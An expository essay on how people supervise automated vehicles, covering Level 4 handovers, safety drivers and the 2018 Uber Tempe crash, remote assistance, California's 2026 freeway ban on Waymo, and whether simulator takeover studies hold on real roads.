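The owner of a Level 4 car with a steering wheel may want to take over because the car is too slow, or because a lorry looks too close. SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay handing over control when the occupant asks for it. The delay could stop someone from taking over halfway through an evasive manoeuvre, but it could also hold back an occupant who has noticed the system making a real mistake.

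The simulator evidence on unnecessary interventions comes from lower levels of automation. In Körber and colleagues' Level 3 study, some drivers overruled the system in harmless situations. In Louw and colleagues' fog experiment, none of the drivers who took over before the car in front braked went on to crash. Early intervention is therefore not always harmful, but those drivers had heard an alert and knew that the system might need them.

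Suppose a Level 4 system mishandles 1 in 10,000 situations that look alarming, while a person who has just looked up from a book mishandles 1 in 500. Someone who took over every time would make things go wrong 20 times as often. Intervening would reduce errors only if the chance that the system was failing rose above 1 in 500. A lorry drifting a little closer is weak evidence of failure, because lorries also do this when the system is working. The automated car driving between traffic cones into a closed lane is much stronger evidence.

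To replace these invented numbers, researchers could let occupants intervene in a simulator, then rerun each scene with the automation left on and compare the outcomes.

### The safety driver's Level 2 task

California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, describes autonomous vehicles in draft rules as driving without a human's active physical control or monitoring. A Level 4 prototype is designed to do this, but its developer doesn't yet know whether it can. Developers therefore put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes without relying on a warning. The safety driver has the same task as a Level 2 driver, with all the same problems of supervision.

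California's 2026 rules require companies to test with a safety driver, and then to complete driverless testing, before they apply for commercial deployment (Mishra, 2026). Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles (80,000 km) in each phase.

That distance is too short to rule out rare failures. If a car has a constant chance p of a serious failure per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 50,000 faultless miles are still compatible with one serious failure every 16,700 miles. At that rate and an average of 30 mph (48 km/h), a safety driver would wait about 560 hours between serious failures. In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, people could watch effectively for only about half an hour.

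The best-documented failure of a safety driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its report in 2019. This is its reconstruction:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
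| 5.6 s before impact | The radar detects Herzberg while the car is travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | The system keeps changing its classification of her, including vehicle and bicycle, and loses her earlier track each time |
| 1.2 s before | The system identifies a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 s before | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
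| 0.02 s before | The safety driver takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after | The safety driver brakes |

The safety driver looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An emergency stop from 44 mph at 8 metres per second squared takes 24 metres, so she would have had to start braking about 1.2 seconds before impact to stop in time.

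The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking on false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to intervene during it. In the autumn before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions.

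Uber had removed several protections on the assumption that one person would keep watching. The Level 2 experiments give little support for that assumption. The safety driver was still at fault for using her phone, but even with a more conscientious driver, the system would have depended on one person's constant attention.

A modern driver monitoring system might have helped, though not by much in the final seconds. With a three-second limit on glances away, it would have warned her about three seconds before impact. She would have had 1.8 seconds to look up, find a pedestrian in the dark and start braking. The quickest group in Zeeb and colleagues' emergency scenario took 1.63 seconds on average. Warnings earlier in the trip might have helped more, especially if a supervisor at Uber had also received them.

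### Advising a car and driving it from a distance

A remote assistant only advises a driverless car, whereas a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. A poor connection can delay an assistant's advice, but it disrupts all of a remote driver's steering.

Driverless taxis already use remote assistance. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, the NTSB reports. The child had minor injuries.

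A remote assistant can also cause a mistake the car would not have made alone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

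The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Other drivers were passing the bus, which may have made it look as if traffic was free to go. Delay probably didn't cause the error, since the car was stationary and could wait. A better safeguard might be for the car to stay put when its own cameras contradict the answer, or to ask a second person. But assistants can't be blamed for the wider problem in Austin. School Bus Fleet reports at least 19 incidents there in which Waymo cars broke the law around school buses, and the NTSB describes an assistant's error in only one.

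California's new autonomous vehicle regulations include standards for remote operations staff, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also answer calls from police and other first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

Remote driving is harder because the driver sees where the car was a moment ago, and the car receives each command a moment later. In *Teleoperation* (2019), Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues tested how such delays affected 28 drivers in a simulator. A delay of about 300 milliseconds already made their driving worse. In that time a car covers 9 metres at 108 km/h and 2.5 metres at 30 km/h.

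Delay also makes steering unstable. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, sees no change yet, and steers further right. When both corrections take effect, the car swings too far. Even at 12 km/h, a car travels one metre during a 300-millisecond delay. Remote driving is therefore far better suited to moving a stuck car to the roadside than to rescuing one at motorway speed. The connection can also fail completely, so the car still needs a way to stop without help.

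Remote operators also see the road only through screens and don't feel the car brake or lean. People who watched animated traffic clips in Lu, Coster and de Winter's study were in a similar position, and needed about 7 to 12 seconds just to learn where the surrounding cars were. A remote operator may need as long after connecting to a moving car, but can usually take that time if the car is stopped.

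The same start-up time limits how many cars one person can help. Simulator evidence on this is scarce, but a simple calculation illustrates the limit. Suppose one assistant covers 20 cars, each of which needs 30 seconds of help once an hour at a random time. The assistant is busy for 600 seconds an hour, so about one request in six has to wait. If the assistant also needs 20 seconds to understand each new scene, more than one in four has to wait.

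Real requests won't always arrive at random. If seven cars reach the same closed road together and each takes 50 seconds, the last one waits five minutes. A company that staffs its control centre for the average hour would then have too few people.

### California's freeway order against Waymo

Remote assistance helps when a car recognises that it has a problem. But in 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed motorway lanes, apparently sometimes without recognising the closure.

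Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo found that its system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

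A passenger could do very little about this. SFist (2026) quotes a rider who said his car sped through cones and past construction trucks in May while police chased it, and that he "felt utterly helpless". This is a single account from social media, but it fits the passenger's role. Nobody expects a taxi passenger to drive, and Waymo doesn't suggest in its recall report that the riders should have acted.

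Waymo stopped motorway driving, updated the software on 3,871 recalled vehicles and began returning to motorways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

These measures didn't solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all California freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing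 permits.

The DMV called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the vehicles repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. It said the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems.

Waymo responded that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluates its performance, and says it is working with the DMV to resume. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is relevant to the safety of the service as a whole, but it is little evidence of safety in construction zones, which a car might enter many times before a worker is in its path.

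The second recall supports the DMV's concern. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles and that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

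A car that enters a closed lane without detecting the closure fails silently, much like a Level 2 system that follows the wrong lane marking. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for noticing the error, but nobody in a driverless taxi has that job, and a remote assistant who only responds to the car's requests may never be alerted. Waymo could have staff watch cars near known roadworks, but they would then be supervising, and would have the same difficulty staying vigilant as a safety driver while having a worse view of the road.

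Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Their job is to notice a closed lane before the car enters it, possibly after many hours without a mistake by the car.

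## Whether simulator findings hold on the road

Most experiments in this field used simulators, where a crash injures no one. Whether the results apply to real cars depends partly on what people want to use the results for. A regulator setting a minimum warning time needs the right number of seconds, while a designer choosing between a tone and an icon only needs to know which works better.

A simulator has absolute validity if an effect measured in it is the same size as on the road, and relative validity if the effect is at least in the same direction. Suppose reading delays a takeover by 1.5 seconds in a simulator. If reading also causes a 1.5-second delay on the road, the simulator has both kinds of validity for that effect. If the delay on the road is 0.8 seconds, it has only relative validity, and if there is no delay, it has neither.

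### The same request in a simulator and a Tesla

*Transition to Manual: comparing simulator with on-road control transitions* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compares takeovers on the road with those in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator test. In both settings, drivers had no deadline for taking over and received the same spoken and visual requests. The simulator was a stationary Jaguar cab. On the road, drivers used a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on two English motorways, with a safety driver beside them.

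| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drivers | 26 | 12 |
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Shortest and longest | 1.97 and 25.75 s | 1.21 and 15.41 s |
| Median time to hand control to the car | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Drivers resumed control about 1.5 seconds sooner on the road than in the simulator, a difference of 44 metres at 108 km/h. The simulator therefore overestimated takeover time, as Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute most of the gap to the driving environment, including the greater sense of risk on a real road.

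Other differences could also explain much of it. The simulator drivers had to press a touchscreen button in the centre console, while the Tesla drivers could use a stalk by the wheel, the brake or the steering. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training and used driver assistance before, unlike the simulator group.

Eriksson and colleagues argue that the simulator has relative validity because takeover times in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. But the two sets of times came from different people, and the researchers sorted each set from shortest to longest before comparing them. Almost any two lists correlate strongly after sorting. For example, if five simulator drivers take 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 seconds, and the road drivers paired with them take 5, 1, 9, 4 and 2 seconds, the correlation is −0.30. Sorting both lists raises it to 0.99.

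The 0.97 shows that takeover times are distributed similarly in both settings, with many short times and a few very long ones, but not that whatever slows drivers in a simulator also slows them on the road. Testing that would have required varying something, such as whether people were reading, in both settings.

Their data allow one rough comparison between the simulator and the road. In the simulator, drivers took longer to resume control than to hand it over, but on the motorway they were slightly quicker to resume it than to hand it over. The differences are small and the researchers didn't test this contrast, so it doesn't prove that simulators mislead, but it doesn't support relative validity either.

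### Two experiments on a test track

On a test track, researchers can stage a hazard in front of a real car. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) had 17 Volvo employees follow another car on a track near Gothenburg. A driver hidden in the back seat simulated the automation, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The participants played a game on a tablet while the car seemed to drive itself at up to 70 km/h. They then had to take over and steer through a narrow path between cones.

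The drivers took over after 3.22 seconds on average. Pipkorn and colleagues calculated that Zhang and colleagues' synthesis, based almost entirely on simulator studies, predicts 3.20 seconds for the same time budget. A formula from another review predicts 3.75 seconds. The agreement is encouraging for absolute validity, but it may be partly coincidence, because drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds to switch off the automation, which many simulator experiments don't require.

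The drivers seemed to perform better after automation than simulator studies would suggest. Nobody crashed, and they began steering around the cones slightly earlier than in manual driving, though they went a little faster and cornered a little harder. After 14 minutes of automation, four of the 17 drivers failed to switch it off at the first attempt because they released the buttons too soon. None made this mistake after four and a half minutes.

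In this study, the takeover request came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones came into view, whereas many simulator experiments issue it just as the hazard appears. Most drivers had already taken over by the time the cones were visible. The drivers had also practised on the cones. Pipkorn and colleagues leave open whether the real car or the earlier warning made the difference, so the result doesn't establish that simulators exaggerate the harm that automation does to driving.

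*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) describes a later experiment with a more serious hazard. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved aside and revealed a stationary balloon car three seconds ahead. Of the 48 Volvo employees, 17 had received a takeover request nine seconds before they would reach the balloon car, and 16 had received one 18 seconds before. The other 15 drove with adaptive cruise control and received no request.

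Again, nobody crashed. In a very similar scenario on the same kind of track, more than a quarter of Victor and colleagues' Level 2 drivers had hit the object, with no request to alert them. Driving a real car on a track therefore does not guarantee a good response, and the request more plausibly explains the better outcome.

But zero crashes among 33 automated drivers is only limited evidence that the handover is safe. If each driver had a 9% chance of crashing, a group of 33 would still avoid any crash about one time in 20. The experiment can't distinguish a very safe handover from one in which several drivers in a hundred would crash.

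On the track, drivers with a time budget of 18 seconds took about as long to look up, grasp the wheel and switch off the automation as drivers with nine. This seems to contradict simulator studies, in which drivers generally take longer to respond when they have more time, by about 0.27 seconds for each extra second according to a review that Pipkorn and colleagues cite. But the drivers with 18 seconds had no way to know that they had more time, because the display gave everybody the same six-second countdown and the balloon car was not yet in sight when the early request came.

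Drivers who received the early request braked sooner, some before the car in front had moved aside. Pipkorn and colleagues see this as a benefit of early warning. Part of the reason may be that the balloon car was briefly visible over a crest about 11 seconds ahead, when these drivers were probably already in control and watching the road.

### Why 1.14 and 2.72 seconds are not comparable

In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues compare an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds in real cars with the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found across laboratory studies. They take the gap as a sign that simulator times can differ substantially from real ones. The 1.14 seconds comes from Favarò and colleagues' (2019) data on disengagements, occasions when the automation in a manufacturer's test vehicle was switched off and a person took over.

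| | Test-vehicle disengagements | Laboratory experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | Test drivers doing a job | Mostly ordinary volunteers |
| What they do beforehand | Supervise a prototype | Often read, play or type |
| What the average combines | 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers | 520 averages from 129 studies |

A test driver has the same task as a Level 2 driver, but is trained and paid to watch for the system's mistakes. Many of the volunteers in the simulator studies had to put down a tablet and look back at the road before they could take over. If the volunteers took longer than test drivers, these differences could explain the delay even if the simulator had no effect.

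The 1.14-second average is not typical of the four manufacturers, whose own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Counting each manufacturer equally would give an average of at least 1.40 seconds, the result if three averaged 0.83 and one averaged 3.10. The 1.14-second average must therefore mostly reflect the manufacturers with the most recorded takeovers.

A closer comparison would use laboratory drivers who were also supervising the automation. Eriksson and colleagues cite a review in which manual drivers responded to sudden events after about one second, and drivers with Level 1 or 2 automation took another 1.1 to 1.5 seconds when it failed, for a total of about 2.1 to 2.5 seconds. Google's professional test drivers were still faster, averaging 0.84 seconds over 272 events, but training, alertness and the kind of failure could all contribute to the difference.

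### What the syntheses say about realism

Zhang and colleagues found that simulator fidelity, which ranges from a desk with a gaming wheel to a moving cab, had no reliable effect on takeover time. This is useful to a laboratory that can't afford a moving platform, but the comparison is mainly between simulators, since only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Results from another set of 36 simulator papers, published between 2015 and May 2020, seem to support a different answer. The 150 average takeover times in these papers come from four groups of broadly similar experiments. Times were shortest in the group with the simplest experiments, most of which used low-fidelity simulators. This group also had lower crash rates than the group with the most demanding experiments.

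Low fidelity is probably not the reason. In the simple group, more than half of the results came from drivers with no other task. Nearly three-quarters involved no takeover request, so timing started when the danger became visible. The simple group's crash rate was also no lower than that of another group in which 89% of the results came from high-fidelity simulators, though only 22 of the 150 results included a crash rate.

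Vasta and Biondi offer a better test, because they compared Level 2 with manual driving within each experiment and then checked whether the difference depended on the setting. For non-driving tasks, it did:

| Setting | Samples | Increase in non-driving tasks at Level 2 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 3 | 0.76 standard deviations | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Road | 7 | 0.11 standard deviations | −0.07 to 0.29 |

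If scores follow a bell curve, the simulator result would mean that the average Level 2 driver does more of these tasks than about 78% of manual drivers. The road result would put the figure at 54%, close to the 50% that would mean no difference. Even the upper end of the road interval is well below the simulator average.

A simulator driver who picks up a task risks nothing and may think the researchers expect it, so the larger increase in simulators is not surprising. The road figure could be too low, since researchers in most of the road studies were watching the drivers or had restricted phone use, as Vasta and Biondi note. The increase for someone alone in their own car might fall anywhere between the two figures. The 0.76 comes from three simulator samples with inconsistent results, so it is no basis for predicting what owners do.

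Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference between road and simulator for gaze or workload. The gaze comparison used six road samples and 11 simulator samples, too few to establish that the settings are equivalent. It is still the best available support for relative validity, because people look away from the road more at Level 2 and this doesn't seem to happen only in laboratories.

### How participants differ from owners

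The most obvious problem with simulators is the lack of danger, but its effect is hard to predict. On a real road, fear might make drivers respond faster, as Eriksson and colleagues suggest, or supervise more carefully and so need less time to respond. It might also make some drivers brake too hard. Test tracks reduce this problem but do not remove it.

Frequent events probably shorten takeover times. People respond about a second faster the second time, and Eriksson and colleagues' drivers had about 12 takeovers in 20 minutes. The lack of real danger in a simulator could therefore make the average takeover time too long, while practice makes it too short. If the average matches the one on the road, these errors may have cancelled out, and they might not do so in the next experiment.

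Researchers can make events rarer in real vehicles too. TU Dresden (2022) describes an experiment in which the car drove several uneventful laps of a circuit before anything went wrong. In three of the conditions, it then crossed a stop line, drifted slowly into the opposite lane or swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there, without warning the driver. This is closer to what an owner might face, although a few laps give drivers little time to learn to trust a car.

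Exposure is short in most experiments. In the simulator pilot *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026), each of the 38 participants spent about an hour on sensor fitting, three drives and a final questionnaire. Everyone encountered an unexpected pedestrian before the crash scene, so practice could explain any difference in how they responded to the two events.

In the same study, most participants wore a wristband and answered questions about their stress and sleep for a week before their visit. Differences between people accounted for only 15% of the variation in sleep quality and 39% of the variation in stress. Most of the rest was variation in the same person's answers over the week. A driver who does well after a good night's sleep might do much worse a few days later, and an experiment with one session can't measure that change.

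Hakiminejad and colleagues recruited participants with an average age of 28 from a university community. The Volvo employees on the test track were older, with average ages of 38 and 44, but people who work for a carmaker may trust its cars more than the public does. Small samples are also unlikely to include the very slow drivers who matter most for safety.

Vasta and Biondi found stronger signs of publication bias for non-driving tasks than for workload, and none for gaze. This is another reason to give the gaze finding more weight than the finding on non-driving tasks.

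### Level 2 over weeks and months

Naturalistic studies record people during everyday trips, which removes most of the artificial features of an experiment. Vasta and Biondi's tables include several road studies that lasted for weeks or longer. All of the differences below are between Level 2 and manual driving:

| Study | Drivers | Length | Non-driving tasks at Level 2 | Looking away at Level 2 |
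|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues (2021), first sample | 30 | A year or more | More visual and manual tasks | More |
| Dunn and colleagues (2021), second sample | 120 | A year or more | No more visual or manual tasks | No difference |
| Noble and colleagues (2021) | 19 | Up to a year | No overall difference, but more phone browsing | More, with longer longest glances |
| Reagan and colleagues (2021) | 10 | 4 weeks | No overall difference, but more phone handling later on | Not listed |
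| Cooper and colleagues (2023) | 30 | 6 to 8 weeks | No difference | Not listed |

These results are more mixed and less alarming than the simulator average, but they still give reason for concern. In two of the studies, the overall figure masks an increase in phone use, which takes drivers' eyes off the road and usually occupies a hand. In Reagan and colleagues' study, the increase appeared only in the later part, which is consistent with drivers relaxing as they come to trust the system. A single simulator session couldn't have detected this later increase, though ten drivers are too few to confirm the explanation.

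Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers become complacent as they gain experience. This fits the finding that, in two shorter road studies, only experienced users did more non-driving tasks. Another possible explanation is that people who like using their phones are keener to buy and use driving automation.

Cooper and colleagues compared drives in which people were told whether to use the automation with a period in which they could choose. Drivers did fewer non-driving tasks when they could choose than when they were told to drive either with or without the automation. Instructions to keep the system on may therefore create some of the boredom that experiments measure, since a driver who finds supervision dull on an empty motorway could otherwise switch it off.

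However, modes are harder to compare when drivers choose when to use automation. If people use Level 2 mainly on quiet motorways, they might look at their phones more because the road is quiet rather than because of the automation. An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the road the same across modes, which a naturalistic study usually can't do.

### What crash data can attribute to automation

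Studies of this size can't measure crash rates. At Tesla's reported rate of about 0.2 airbag crashes per million miles, 30 drivers covering 12,000 miles a year each would have about one such crash every 14 years, so researchers need data from whole fleets.

In the United States, NHTSA has required manufacturers since 2021 to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. These include crashes in which the driver took over too late, but also some in which the driver had been driving by hand long enough to have caused the crash. Ranking manufacturers by number of reports would be close to meaningless, because the reports don't include miles driven and manufacturers whose cars send crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than those that rely on customer complaints.

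Insurance data cover many more cars and include those without the system. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute, research bodies that American insurers fund, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes. Insurers usually know whether a car has the system but not whether it was on. If drivers use it for a tenth of their mileage, even a large effect would be hard to see in the overall crash rate. The result counts against claims of a big safety benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

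Even when we know whether the system was on, comparing crash rates can mislead because people choose where to use it. Suppose the system has no effect on crashes, and that cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million miles in cities. If motorways account for 80% of the miles with the system on but 20% of the manual miles, and the rest are in cities, the crash rates are 0.8 per million miles with the system on and 1.7 with it off. The system then appears to prevent more than half of crashes. Comparing only motorway miles removes this error, but leaves similar errors from differences in weather, traffic and drivers.

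Investigations of individual crashes show more clearly how supervision fails. Before closing its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those it was visible for ten seconds or more. The driver in the stalled-car example has only ten seconds in total. These crashes are consistent with the experiments in which Level 2 drivers looked away, or looked at the hazard and waited for the car to act.

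NHTSA looked only at crashes, so its files don't show how often drivers using automation fail to react to a hazard they had plenty of time to see. Drivers who noticed the hazard and braked aren't included. There is also no matching set of manual crashes for comparison, and people driving by hand sometimes hit things they had plenty of time to see too.

In a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier. In its 2020 report, the NTSB blamed the system's steering and a driver who was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and found that the car's monitoring of the driver was ineffective. Either an attentive driver or better steering could have prevented the crash, so it makes little sense to attribute it to the human or the automation alone.

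A crash like the stalled-car example has also happened on a real road. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using the hands-free BlueCruise system struck a stationary car at night on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the stationary car's driver. NHTSA later reported that Ford had designed the system's cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to avoid braking for false detections. At those speeds, the driver or any separate emergency braking system had to respond to a stopped car. Investigators can identify this design limit from a single crash, but not whether BlueCruise drivers hit stopped cars more often than other drivers do. For that, researchers would need to know how many stopped cars drivers encounter on the same roads with the system on and off.
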